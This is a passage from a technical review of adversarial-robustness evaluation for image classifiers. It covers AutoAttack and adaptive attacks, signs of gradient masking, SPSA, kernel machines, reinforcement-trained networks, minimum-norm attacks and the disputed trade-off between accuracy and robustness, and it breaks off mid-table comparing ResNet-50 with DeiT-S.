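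Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, designed an attack specifically for this defence. They estimated the average slope of the loss around the image from 20,000 random shifts, which smooths out the jumps. The attack left a ResNet-18 with 0.16% accuracy, where Xiao and colleagues had reported 50.0%. (AutoAttack's 18.50% is for a different network with the same defence, a DenseNet-121.)

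Tramèr and colleagues broke 13 published defences in this way, although nearly all of the original papers already included attacks tailored to their own defence. No single strategy would have worked on all 13, and they concluded that tailored attacks can't be automated. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack only as a minimum test for any new defence.

A more recent defence evades AutoAttack by adding extra classes to the network. A ten-class network gets ten "dummy" classes, one for each real class, and is trained to put adversarial images in the dummy class for their true label. When the network predicts a dummy class, the system reports the matching real class.

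Suppose the logits for a photograph of a cat are 5 for cat, 3 for dog and 2 for dummy cat. An ordinary attack tries to raise some other logit above the one for cat. The easiest way may be to lower cat to 4 and raise dummy cat to 6. This meets the attack's objective, but the system still answers "cat".

Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, lowered the scores of the true class and its dummy class together, adjusting the weight on each during the attack. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, a leading defence that uses dummy classes kept 58.61% accuracy under AutoAttack and 29.52% under the new attack. AutoAttack had overstated the defence's accuracy by 29 points, an error about as large as those it exposed in 2020.

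### Faster attacks and fairer comparisons

AutoAttack's main practical drawback is its cost, most of which comes from attacking nine target classes separately. In April 2026, Al-Najjar and Jelasity, in *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, proposed a hybrid that needs only one untargeted run. It starts Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss and then switches to the DLR loss. Their best version also spends its first few steps pushing each image away from a class that the network considers unlikely. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, they measured:

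| Attack | Accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 70.28% | 272 seconds |
| Auto-PGD, DLR | 68.23% | 276 seconds |
| Hybrid, best version | 67.44% | 275 seconds |
| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | 67.29% | 1,938 seconds |

The hybrid came within 0.15 points of the targeted attack in a seventh of the time. Reversing the two stages, so that DLR came first, was less effective on every network where it was tried.

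*SDM* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) addresses a flaw in the cross-entropy loss. In one example, an altered image has a loss of 1.196, but the network still classifies it correctly, giving the true class a probability of 30% and the next class 20%. Another version of the same image has a lower loss, 1.057, but fools the network, which gives one wrong class 57% and the true class 35%. An attack that only maximises the loss would select the first image. SDM first lowers the true class's probability, then lowers the probabilities of the lower-ranked classes one at a time so that the leading wrong class's probability rises.

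On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, SDM's average success rate was 0.25 points lower than AutoAttack's, but SDM used 15–20% of the computation. Liu and colleagues also report that SDM beat Auto-PGD by 4.2 points for a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10. But their Auto-PGD results there are within a point of ordinary PGD's, so they probably ran Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss, and much of the 4.2-point difference may come from the choice of loss.

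Their results also show that a weak attack can exaggerate the difference between two defences. The table gives the attack success rates on CIFAR-10 for the ResNet-34 trained with plain adversarial training and with MART, a variant of it.

| Attack | Plain adversarial training | MART | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 500 iterations | 56.55% | 48.47% | 8.08 points |
| SDM, 500 iterations | 58.79% | 54.43% | 4.36 points |
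| AutoAttack | 58.70% | 55.10% | 3.60 points |

More than half of MART's apparent advantage under PGD disappears under AutoAttack. SDM also has a weakness, because it has no automatic step size and adds new settings. When SDM had only 10 iterations, dividing them badly among its stages lowered the average success rate by 4.54 points. Liu and colleagues recommend settings but acknowledge that new networks or datasets may need others.

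New attacks often look better than old ones partly because their designers choose the comparison. AttackBench is meant to prevent this by giving every attack the same maximum number of queries and keeping the best adversarial example found. Cinà and colleagues used it to test 102 implementations of 20 attacks. They found five programming errors, and different implementations of the same attack sometimes gave very different results.

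AttackBench scores each attack by the area under its robustness curve, which plots robust accuracy against the perturbation limit. Let A be this area for the attack, A* the area when the best result of all attacks counts for each image, and B the area if no attack ever succeeded. The score is

(B − A) / (B − A*)

If B is 9, A* is 3 and A is 4.5, the score is 4.5/6 = 0.75. An attack scores 1 only if it matches the combined result of all the attacks. Only a few implementations outperformed the rest. The published version, *AttackBench* (2025), advises researchers to test new defences with attacks other than the usual ones.

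AutoAttack is still the usual test. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (September 2026) describes it as the standard tool of RobustBench. But studies that report AutoAttack results don't always run the same attack. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB, uses 40 steps instead of 100, and tests a quarter of the CIFAR images (2,500) to save computation. With that many images, an accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of about two points from sampling alone, so small differences from leaderboard scores mean little.

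Most of the models in these retests were adversarially trained. RobustBench uses a single perturbation limit for each dataset and norm, and under the maximum norm the limit is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. These limits are too large to show differences in robustness among most networks with standard training. Liu and colleagues included one undefended model in their ImageNet tests, a CLIP network that OpenAI trained to match images with captions. At ε = 8/255, its accuracy fell from 51.24% to 2.45% under PGD, 1.68% under Auto-PGD and 0.75% under SDM.

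## Kernel machines and reinforcement-trained classifiers tested in 2026

Two studies from 2026 report that some image classifiers resist gradient attacks without adversarial training. The November study tested kernel machines, which classify an image by comparing it with the training images, and the June study tested neural networks trained by reinforcement learning. Both kinds often kept far more accuracy under attack than ordinary networks did. Both studies included checks for whether the attack itself was failing.

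### Signs that an attack has failed

Most of these checks go back to Athalye and colleagues, who examined nine defences from a 2018 machine-learning conference. Seven of the defences relied on obfuscated gradients, the group's term for gradients that a defence's design makes useless to an attacker. Some used operations that have no usable gradient. Others added randomness, or chained so many computations together that the gradient vanished or exploded. New attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partially.

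The group listed five signs that a gradient attack is failing:

- A single-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one. The iterative attack has probably got stuck.
- An attack without access to the gradients succeeds more often than one with it. The second attacker knows everything the first one knows, so it should never do worse.
- The attack fails on some images even without a perturbation limit, when it could replace the whole picture.
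- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none.
- Raising the limit doesn't raise the success rate.

The first sign can also come from bad settings, as with the network-traffic detector described earlier, where ten small steps could not reach the limit. The third sign is easy to test for at ε = 127.5, half the pixel range. An attacker can then turn every image into the same uniform grey, for which the model can give only one answer. With ten equally common classes, the true robust accuracy is therefore at most 10%, and an attack that leaves accuracy above that has failed.

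For the second sign, researchers use either an attack that only queries the model or a transfer attack, which makes adversarial examples on one model and tries them on another. An altered image that fools the target is an adversarial example regardless of how it was made. One of the seven defences, thermometer encoding, turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. With adversarial training added, it kept 80% accuracy under its designers' iterative attack but only 67% on images transferred from another network, so the iterative attack had missed adversarial examples for at least 13% of the images. Athalye and colleagues then replaced the encoding's sharp steps with a smooth function when computing gradients, and accuracy fell to 30%, which meant the transfer test had revealed only about a quarter of the overestimate.

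If the gradient-free attack does worse than the gradient attack, that doesn't rule out masking, because both may have missed the same adversarial examples. The squeezed MNIST network that Mosbach and colleagues tested would have passed this check, because its accuracy was 54.1% under the gradient-free attack SPSA and 39.0% under a moderately tuned gradient attack. Yet the strongest attack reduced its accuracy to 5.0%. The outcome of the check also depends on how well the researcher tunes the gradient attack, since SPSA beat the default version.

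*A Comparative Study of Adversarial Robustness in CNN and CNN-ANFIS Architectures* (Shankar, Dogga and Cohen, 2026) compares three ordinary networks with versions that end in a set of fuzzy-logic rules. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the gradient-free Square Attack beat PGD on all six models at ε = 2/255, though not at 8/255. The paper overlooks this warning that PGD may have been too weak. The PGD step was ε/35, which needs 35 steps to reach the limit from the original image, and the paper doesn't state how many it took. On MNIST, the six models kept 84% to 98% accuracy at ε = 0.3, where Mosbach's standard network fell to 0%. The attacks were probably too weak to support the paper's conclusion that the fuzzy rules make a ResNet-18 more robust.

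### How SPSA estimates a gradient

SPSA stands for simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation. It shifts all the pixels at once by a small amount c, in a random pattern Δ of +1s and −1s, and measures the loss. It then measures the loss for the opposite shift. The estimated gradient is

ĝ = [L(x + cΔ) − L(x − cΔ)] / (2c) · Δ

averaged over several random patterns. For the two-pixel gradient (3, −1) from the first section, the pattern (+1, +1) gives an estimate of (2, 2), and the pattern (+1, −1) gives (4, −4). Their average is (3, −1), the exact gradient.

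The estimate needs many more patterns when an image has more pixels. An MNIST-sized image has 784 pixels, and the estimate for each one includes noise from the other 783. If all the gradient's entries are equally large, 16 patterns give the correct sign for about 56% of the pixels, and 32 patterns for about 58%. The November study used 16 patterns, or 32 for one type of model, while Mosbach and colleagues used 8,192 samples per step on MNIST, enough to get about 99% of the signs right.

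### Kernel machines

Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, compared several kernel machines with neural networks. A kernel machine gives image x the following score for each class:

f(x) = α₁K(x, x₁) + α₂K(x, x₂) + … + αₙK(x, xₙ)

The kernel K measures how similar x is to each training image, and training sets the weights α. The Gaussian kernel is exp(−d²/2σ²) and the basic Laplacian kernel is exp(−d/σ), where d is the Euclidean distance between x and the training image and σ controls how fast similarity falls as d grows. With σ = 1, a training image at distance 1 has a Gaussian similarity of 0.61 and one at distance 2 has 0.14.

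The study trained the weights with ridge regression, which minimises squared error; logistic regression, which minimises cross-entropy; and support vector machines (SVMs), which penalise answers that are wrong or only narrowly right. Its main datasets were FashionMNIST (clothing), KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters) and QMNIST (digits). The perturbation limit, ε, ranged from 0.1/255 to 55/255. The study attacked each model with PGD, using 100 steps of ε/10, and with Auto-PGD, both with the cross-entropy loss, and reports the lower of the two accuracies. It calls the second attack AutoAttack, although Auto-PGD is only one component of AutoAttack.

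The table shows accuracy under PGD. None of these models had adversarial training.

| Model | FashionMNIST, no attack | FashionMNIST, 8/255 | KMNIST, 8/255 | KMNIST, 20/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 | 93.57% | 0.02% | 94.99% | 30.65% |
| LeNet-5 | 90.54% | 26.88% | 87.34% | 57.57% |
| Gaussian SVM | 89.62% | 50.67% | 82.99% | 49.51% |
| Laplacian SVM | 90.01% | 69.11% | 82.89% | 60.43% |
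| Laplacian ridge regression | 90.26% | 66.33% | 86.67% | 69.53% |
| Laplacian logistic regression | 88.18% | 73.03% | 85.08% | 62.61% |

On FashionMNIST, every kernel machine in the table beat both neural networks by a wide margin. On KMNIST, the order depended on the perturbation limit, and WideResNet, a large modern network, scored highest at 8/255 but lowest at 20/255. On pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, kernel machines led fully connected networks by at most about four points, and LeNet was more robust than the kernel machines under the maximum norm.

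Gaussian logistic regression kept 73.4% accuracy on KMNIST at a perturbation limit of 40/255. An adversarially trained LeNet kept 28.0%, but it was trained with a limit of only 16/255.

### The kernel model that failed the check

Yadav and colleagues compared PGD with SPSA to look for gradient masking. Some of their results at ε = 8/255 were:

| Model | Dataset | PGD | SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplacian ridge regression | FashionMNIST | 66.33% | 78.63% |
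| Gaussian logistic regression | FashionMNIST | 72.30% | 78.51% |
| Gaussian random features | FashionMNIST | 42.91% | 49.19% |
| Laplacian random features | KMNIST | 84.62% | 30.12% |

The last model clearly failed. Random-feature classifiers approximate a kernel with thousands of random waves, so they don't have to compare each new image with every training image. For the Laplacian kernel, the wave frequencies come from a distribution that produces some very large values, which Yadav and colleagues blame for the masking.

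A single pixel shows how that could happen. If its value x ranges from 0 to 1, the wave cos(1000x) completes half a cycle whenever x changes by 0.0031, which is also the attack's step size at ε = 8/255. Each step therefore moves x by half a cycle, and the slope at the start doesn't predict whether the wave will be higher or lower where the step ends.

The PGD results for this model were suspicious even without the SPSA results. Accuracy fell only from 87.22% to 81.08% as the limit grew from 1/255 to 20/255, and it was still 59.37% at 55/255, where LeNet scored 0.07%.

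The other models passed, but the test was too weak to confirm Yadav and colleagues' claim that these models' gradients are not masked. On KMNIST at 32/255, the Gaussian SVM kept 71.08% accuracy under SPSA and 13.68% under PGD. An attack that misses so many adversarial examples can do worse than PGD even on a model with badly masked gradients. The SPSA figures for Gaussian logistic regression also cover only FashionMNIST and QMNIST, not KMNIST, where that model had its most striking result.

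On FashionMNIST, the accuracy of Laplacian logistic regression under PGD fell from 48.19% at 20/255 to 33.83% at 32/255, but then only to 30.61% at 40/255. Accuracy that levels off well above zero can mean that the attack is getting stuck.

Yadav and colleagues doubt they overestimated robustness, because kernel machines should have smooth loss surfaces that suit gradient attacks. They also estimated the smallest change that fools each model. For the median KMNIST image, this change was nearly twice as large for logistic regression as for adversarially trained networks. But the estimate relies on the same kind of gradient attack, so gradient masking would inflate it too.

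Kernel machines' lead over ordinary networks on FashionMNIST is probably partly real, since several different kernel machines lead by about 40 points. The claim that they can match or beat adversarially trained networks is less certain. Checking it with transferred images, the margin loss and a test at ε = 127.5 would take little compute.

### Classifiers trained by reinforcement learning

Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained networks by trial and error in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*. For each training image, the network picks a class, half the time according to its own probabilities and half the time at random. If the pick is right, training raises the probability of that class; otherwise the image has no effect.

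This method amounts to standard training that skips images at random, more often when p_y, the probability the network gives the true class, is low. When the pick is right, the loss is −ln p_y, the ordinary cross-entropy loss. With ten classes, the chance of a right pick is 0.05 + 0.5p_y, which is 50% when p_y is 0.9 and 10% when it is 0.1. The method also ran for 2,000 passes through the data, compared with 100 for standard training, so the study can't separate the effect of the rewards from that of longer training.

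The main attack limited the Euclidean norm of the change, which measures its overall length, to 7.0. This is enough to change every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 32 on the 0-to-255 scale. The attack took 250 steps of length 0.3 along the gradient rather than its sign. The table shows the accuracy of a six-layer network on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | Standard training | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
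| None | 90.74% | 88.50% |
| Gradient steps, Euclidean limit 7.0 | 5.00% | 55.77% |
| Images made on the standard network | 5.81% | 8.29% |
| Sign steps, ε = 8/255 | 13.35% | 15.76% |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 15.42% | 16.71% |
| AutoAttack, including Square Attack | 11.6% | 11.96% |

In the transfer test, images made on the standard network reduced the reinforcement-trained network's accuracy to 8.29%, so at least 47 points of its earlier 55.77% did not reflect real robustness. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that reinforcement learning makes adversarial examples harder to find but doesn't remove them. They still see a practical benefit, because attackers need more than standard PGD. Athalye and colleagues had rejected this kind of argument in 2018, writing that a defence is no more robust than another just because attacking it takes ten seconds instead of one.

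Zou and colleagues read the last row as the result of Square Attack alone and conclude that reinforcement learning gives no advantage against query-based attacks. The row is probably the combined result of all the attacks, since accuracy never rises from one component to the next. They also give AutoAttack's perturbation limit as 7.0 without naming a norm. The results look more like a maximum-norm limit of 7/255, so the drop from 55.77% to 16.71% may come from both the change of norm and the better attack.

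The sign attack also provides a check on the Euclidean results. If no pixel value changes by more than 16/255, the Euclidean length of the change is at most (16/255) × √3072, or 3.48. Every adversarial example from the sign attack at 16/255 therefore also lies within a Euclidean limit of 3.5. The table compares the reported accuracies with the upper bounds this implies, assuming that both attacks used the same networks.

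| Euclidean limit | Reinforcement learning, reported | Reinforcement learning, upper bound | Standard training, reported | Standard training, upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 69.05% | 15.76% | 17.59% | 13.35% |
| 3.5 | 65.52% | 4.18% | 14.26% | 0.29% |
| 7.0 | 55.77% | 4.18% | 5.00% | 0.29% |

At a limit of 3.5, reinforcement learning seems to add 51 points of robustness, but its true advantage can't exceed 4.18 points.

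The Euclidean attack also failed on some networks with standard training. A pretrained ResNet-18 kept 67.61% accuracy when the attack used the network's own gradients, but 58.02% on attack images generated with an adversarially trained version. Zou and colleagues attribute the high accuracy of their standard ResNet-18s to the architecture, but the lower accuracy on transferred images suggests that the attack was failing.

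They attribute the failure on the reinforcement-trained network to its small, unstable gradients. During the attack, successive gradients on the standard network pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine of about 0.8. On the reinforcement-trained network the average was about −0.2, so the gradient tended to reverse from one step to the next, as it does when an attack overshoots. The step size was fixed at 0.3, and smaller steps might have worked better. Gradient size is a less convincing explanation because the attack rescales every gradient to the same length before each step.

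The study claims real robustness for a combination of reinforcement learning and adversarial training. Under AutoAttack, the combination kept 32.41% accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 19.55% for adversarial training alone. The lead was only about one percentage point on CIFAR-100 and on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. This claim is better supported than the one for reinforcement learning alone, because the CIFAR-10 lead survives several kinds of attack. However, the combined network's gradients are also a poor guide for the Euclidean attack, which left 46.91% accuracy when it used them and 22.56% when it used images from the other adversarially trained network.

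## Eighteen ImageNet classifiers compared by smallest successful perturbation

A researcher can look for the smallest change that makes each model misclassify each image, instead of fixing a perturbation limit and counting errors. This can separate models that all score zero at the usual limits. In *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018) compared 18 ImageNet classifiers this way and concluded that more accurate networks are easier to fool.

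All 18 networks had standard training. They ranged from AlexNet (2012) to NASNet (2017), with accuracies from 41.5% to 82.7%. Su and colleagues attacked every network on the same 1,000 random validation images, excluding any that the network already misclassified. Their main results are for targeted attacks with a random target class.

### Success rates near zero or near 100%

Success rates did little to distinguish the networks. The targeted single-step attack succeeded on fewer than 3% of images at every setting, while the iterative attack had a high success rate on every network after only ten iterations.

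Attack success rates don't show which model is more robust when the perturbation limit, ε, is far from the changes needed to fool the models. Suppose every image needs a change of 1 to 3 to fool model A and 4 to 6 to fool model B. At ε = 8 the attack fools both models on every image, and at ε = 0.5 it fools neither model on any image. Only a limit in between shows that B is more robust. In the study's transfer tests, ε was 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, but even AlexNet, the most robust network, needed an average change of less than 0.04.

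Su and colleagues also used Carlini and Wagner's attack, which can require the target class's logit to exceed all others by a fixed gap, κ. With κ = 0, the attack succeeded on almost every image for nearly all the networks. With κ = 40, success rates differed widely, but the differences were misleading. The attack almost never succeeded on MobileNet-0.50-160, a small network designed for phones, even though this network was among those that could be fooled with the smallest changes.

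Su and colleagues advise against using success at a fixed logit gap as a measure of robustness, because the range of the logits differs between networks. If a network's logits never differ by more than 30, no image can produce a gap of 40, however easy the network is to fool.

### Binary search for the smallest limit

To find the smallest successful ε for each image, Su and colleagues used binary search. In general, the method works as follows:

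1. Start with a lower limit of 0, where the model is still right, and an upper limit at which the attack succeeds.
2. Run the whole attack at the midpoint.
3. If it succeeds, make the midpoint the new upper limit. If it fails, make it the new lower limit.
4. Repeat until the two limits are close enough, and report the upper one.

For example, a search between 0 and 16 on the 0-to-255 scale might go like this:

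| Run | ε | Result | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | success | 0 to 8 |
| 2 | 4 | failure | 4 to 8 |
| 3 | 6 | success | 4 to 6 |
| 4 | 5 | failure | 5 to 6 |

The search reports 6. Each run halves the range, so ten runs would narrow it to about 0.016.

The method assumes that an attack that succeeds at one limit also succeeds at every larger one. An adversarial example within the smaller limit also lies within the larger one, but the attack may no longer find it. Su and colleagues used a step size of ε/T, so raising the limit also made the steps larger. In their tests, the targeted single-step attack succeeded less often as ε grew.

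If the attack in the example succeeded at 5, 6 and every limit from 12 upward, but failed from 7 to 11, the search would try 8, 12, 10 and 11, and report 12. That is more than twice the smallest successful limit, 5.

### The reported trade-off with accuracy

Su and colleagues found that the smallest change needed to fool a network fell in proportion to the logarithm of its error rate. For the iterative attack, with pixel values from 0 to 1, they fitted the line

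smallest change = 0.062 + 0.029 · ln(1 − accuracy)

Halving the error rate lowers the result by 0.029 × ln 2, or about 0.02. The table applies the formula to the six networks used to fit it. The measured values appear only in a graph.

| Network | Accuracy | Smallest change, from the formula | On the 0-to-255 scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.9% | 0.038 | 9.6 |
| VGG 19 | 71.1% | 0.026 | 6.6 |
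| VGG 16 | 71.5% | 0.026 | 6.5 |
| ResNet-v2-152 | 77.8% | 0.018 | 4.7 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 80.4% | 0.015 | 3.8 |
| NASNet | 82.7% | 0.011 | 2.8 |

The choice of these six networks makes the trade-off look more general than it is. They form the Pareto frontier, so no other network in the study beat any of them on both accuracy and robustness. Of any two networks on the frontier, the more accurate one must be less robust, or it would beat the other on both measures. The line would therefore slope downward even if accuracy and robustness were unrelated across the 18 networks.

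Some other results go against the trade-off between accuracy and robustness. MobileNet-0.50-160 was the third least accurate network, at 59.1%, and also one of the most vulnerable. Within the ResNet, DenseNet and Inception families, deeper networks were slightly more robust under the maximum norm and also tended to be more accurate. ResNet accuracy, for example, rose from 75.6% with 50 layers to 77.8% with 152.

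Su and colleagues concluded that architecture affects robustness more than size does, because networks in the same family were similarly robust. Architecture could also explain much of the slope, because the three most robust networks on the frontier, AlexNet and the two VGG networks, have similar designs, and the other three come from later families.

The formula can't hold for much more accurate networks either. At an accuracy of 88.2%, it gives a perturbation size of zero, which would mean that the network makes mistakes on unchanged images.

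### Comparing the same images

Leaving out misclassified images means each network is tested on a different set of images. The more accurate network is tested on more of the hard images, which it may only just classify correctly, and these lower its average smallest perturbation.

Suppose model A classifies 500 of 1,000 images correctly, and each of those images must be changed by 4 to fool it. Model B matches A on those 500 and also classifies 300 harder images correctly, each of which needs a change of only 1. The average change over correctly classified images is 4 for A and 2.9 for B, so B looks less robust even though it is at least as good on every image. If misclassified images count as needing a change of zero, the averages become 2.0 for A and 2.3 for B.

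To check for this problem, Su and colleagues repeated the test on the 327 images that all 18 networks classified correctly, and found the same trend. Differences in the excluded images therefore can't be the whole explanation. But these images were easy, since even the network with 41.5% accuracy got them right, and the result may not apply to harder ones. The strength of the trend is also unclear, because the paper gives the same maximum-norm formula for this test as for another test that targeted the least likely class. One of the two is probably a copying mistake.

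### Errors that can reorder the models

The smallest change that an attack finds is an upper bound on the true minimum. There is no reason to expect the attack to overestimate every model's minimum by the same proportion, so the ranking could be wrong.

The step size of ε/T may be one source of uneven errors. A pixel reaches the limit only if its gradient keeps the same sign through all T iterations. In a ten-step run, one step in the opposite direction leaves the pixel at 0.8ε, and two leave it at 0.6ε.

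Suppose fooling model A requires changing the important pixels by 4, and the signs never flip. The search correctly finds ε = 4. Fooling model B requires a change of only 3.5, but its loss surface is bumpier and each important pixel takes two wrong steps. The attack on B therefore needs ε = 3.5/0.6, or about 5.8, which makes B appear more robust than A.

Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2019), in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*, measured how uneven such errors can be. They compared PGD with a new attack on several networks, trying many settings for each image and keeping the best result. On a ResNet-50 with standard training, at ε = 0.0006, accuracy was 51.0% under PGD and 37.0% under the new attack, so PGD had overestimated robust accuracy by at least 14 points. On Mądry's adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, at ε = 0.03, the two attacks gave nearly the same accuracy,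 57.1% and 57.0%.

The results also suggest that the perturbations Su's attack found were much larger than the true minimum. In a targeted test, the new attack succeeded on most images for the ResNet-50 at ε = 0.002, about a ninth of the 0.018 that Su's formula gives for ResNet-v2-152. The networks and the choice of target classes differ, so not all of the gap is due to Su's attack.

An ε of 0.0006 is 0.15 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale. Ordinary image files store pixel values as whole numbers, so they can't hold such a small change. Comparisons at this scale therefore measure how close images are to being misclassified, but don't show whether someone could fool the network with an altered image file.

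### Averages and medians

Su and colleagues calculated their distortions from successful attacks only. This made little difference in their study, where nearly all attacks succeeded, but in general it leaves out the most robust images. A better attack can then even make a model look more robust. In the example below, the second attack matches the first on four images and also succeeds on the fifth.

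| Attack | Smallest changes found | Average of successes | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1, 2, 3, 4, failure | 2.5 | 3 |
| Second | 1, 2, 3, 4, 30 | 8 | 3 |

The median here treats the perturbation size as infinite when an attack fails. Brendel and colleagues reported medians for most norms, and later work assigns a size of zero to images that the model misclassifies unchanged. With both conventions, the median is the perturbation limit at which the model misclassifies half of all test images. A stronger attack can lower the median but never raise it, and every model is scored on the same images.

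A model with less than 50% accuracy before the attack has a median of zero, as the smallest MobileNet would in Su's study. The median is also only one point on the robustness curve, so two models with the same median can differ a lot at other perturbation limits.

### Attacks that look for the minimum directly

Binary search is slow because it runs a complete attack for each limit. Minimum-norm attacks look for the smallest change in a single run. Cinà and colleagues explain that this is harder than raising the loss within a fixed limit, because the requirement that the model be wrong is not differentiable, so gradient descent can't handle it directly.

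Brendel and colleagues' attack starts from an image that the model classifies differently from the original. It uses up to ten steps of binary search between the two images to find the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes, and then moves along the boundary toward the original. At each step, it estimates the boundary's direction from the gradient of the difference between two class scores, and takes the short step along the boundary that brings the image closest to the original.

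Staying near the boundary helps because gradients there are more likely to be useful. The attack also has no fixed ε, although the researcher still has to limit how far it moves in each step.

The Fast Minimum-Norm attack (FMN), which Pintor, Roli and colleagues, in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, proposed in 2021, usually starts from the original image and adjusts ε as it goes. Until it finds an adversarial example, it estimates the distance to the boundary with the linear approximation behind the single-step attack. Under the maximum norm, this gives

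ε = current change + (true class's logit − highest wrong logit) / (|g₁| + … + |gₙ|)

where g is the gradient of the difference between the two logits. If the original image has a logit difference of 2 and the absolute values of the gradient's entries add up to 500, the first estimate is ε = 0.004. After each estimate, the attack takes a gradient step and clips the result to the new limit.

Once the attack has made the model misclassify the image, it lowers ε by a small percentage when the current image is adversarial and raises it when it is not. These adjustments shrink during the run, so the image settles near the decision boundary. Pintor and colleagues report that the attack rarely needs more than 100 steps.

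They also compared it with PGD on two ImageNet networks with standard training, using 1,000 images and 1,000 queries per image. The table gives the attack success rates. The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes to all the pixels.

| Norm and limit | Attack | ResNet-18 | VGG 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1, 1.0 | PGD | 31.4% | 30.4% |
| L1, 1.0 | FMN | 38.4% | 39.8% |
| Euclidean, 0.15 | PGD | 61.7% | 61.4% |
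| Euclidean, 0.15 | FMN | 65.8% | 66.2% |
| Maximum, 0.0004 | PGD | 51.0% | 49.0% |
| Maximum, 0.0004 | FMN | 55.2% | 49.0% |

Under the first two norms, VGG 16 looks slightly more robust with PGD and slightly less robust with FMN, but these differences are too small to mean much with 1,000 images. Under the maximum norm, the stronger attack increases VGG 16's lead from 2.0 to 6.2 points. Changing the attack thus has at least as large an effect as changing the network.

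More recently, Scionis and colleagues combined several such attacks, keeping the smallest change that any of them finds for each image. One is a new version of Auto-PGD that shrinks ε after a success, enlarges it after a failure, and changes the step size in proportion. The 30 models in their 2026 benchmark were all adversarially trained, so the results can't show whether accuracy and robustness conflict in standard networks.

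### Evidence on the trade-off since 2025

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) found the opposite relationship to Su's. Across 326 ImageNet models, the more accurate ones tended to keep a larger share of their accuracy under attack. Adversarial training, which some of the models had, can't explain this positive relationship because it tends to lower accuracy and raise robustness.

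Hesse and colleagues used weak attacks, though, combining the results of a single-step attack and ten steps of PGD, both at ε = 8/255. In one comparison, 19 networks trained with a long modern recipe called A1 scored 0.47, and ordinary versions scored 0.12 (1 would mean that the attack caused no errors). Hesse and colleagues suggest that the recipe moves decision boundaries farther from the images. But under AutoAttack the scores were 0.05 and 0.03, so nearly all of the apparent gain came from using weak attacks.

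They kept the weaker attacks for their main results because AutoAttack left nearly all networks without adversarial training with scores below 0.1. Su and colleagues had encountered the same ceiling. Weakening the attack spreads the scores out, but the differences partly reflect how well each network resists a weak attack. Lowering ε would have spread them out without this problem. The positive relationship also held under AutoAttack, but so many scores were near zero that we can learn little from it about standard networks.

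*Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) includes a test at a more suitable limit, ε = 0.25, which is probably a Euclidean limit. It covers four networks with standard training on a 100-class subset of ImageNet:

| Network | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.00% | 45.92% |
| Wide ResNet-50-2 | 80.50% | 51.44% |
| VGG-16-BN | 82.52% | 41.36% |
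| DenseNet-161 | 83.30% | 57.48% |

The most accurate network was also the most robust, and the second most accurate, a VGG network, was the least robust, so these results show no trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Su's VGG networks were among the most robust, possibly because they lacked the batch normalisation that this version adds to the original VGG design. With only four networks and one attack, the order could also reflect how well the attack worked on each network.

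In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) searched for the smallest Euclidean change that would move each of 100 CIFAR-10 images across the decision boundary, using a general-purpose optimiser instead of a standard attack. The distances differed little between a ResNet-50 and a much larger WideResNet, both with standard training. Both are residual networks, so this fits Su's finding that networks in the same family have similar robustness.

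For the median image, the smallest perturbation that fooled the ResNet-50 was between 0.1 and 0.25 with standard training and between 0.5 and 1 with adversarial training. Paiton and colleagues conclude that the training method affects the size of this perturbation far more than architecture or accuracy does.

*VanillaBench* (2026) reports that adversarially trained ImageNet models are 8.5 to 20 percentage points less accurate than standard versions of the same architecture. That difference is between two ways of training a network, so it doesn't imply that the more accurate of two standard networks is easier to fool.

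## ResNet-50 against DeiT-S and the effect of the training recipe

Networks with different architectures usually also differ in their training recipes, including the optimiser, the number of epochs and the alterations to the training images. This makes it hard to judge early reports that vision transformers resist attacks better than convolutional networks.

A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position in an image. ResNet-50 is a popular example with about 25 million parameters. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and uses self-attention to combine information from any patch with any other. DeiT-S is a small vision transformer with about 22 million parameters, trained on ImageNet alone.

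Shao (2021), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, found transformers more robust than convolutional networks and suggested that transformers rely less on fine, high-frequency patterns. *Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs* (2021) reached the same conclusion for a wide range of white-box attacks. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, argued that such comparisons were unfair because they often set ResNet-50 against ViT-B, a transformer with 86 million parameters, and because the networks also differed in training data, epochs and data augmentation (random alterations to the training images).

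### A small lead at a very small limit

Bai and colleagues compared ResNet-50 with DeiT-S instead. They trained both on ImageNet for 100 epochs, without adversarial examples, and attacked them with AutoAttack, the four-attack ensemble:

| Perturbation limit | DeiT-S | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
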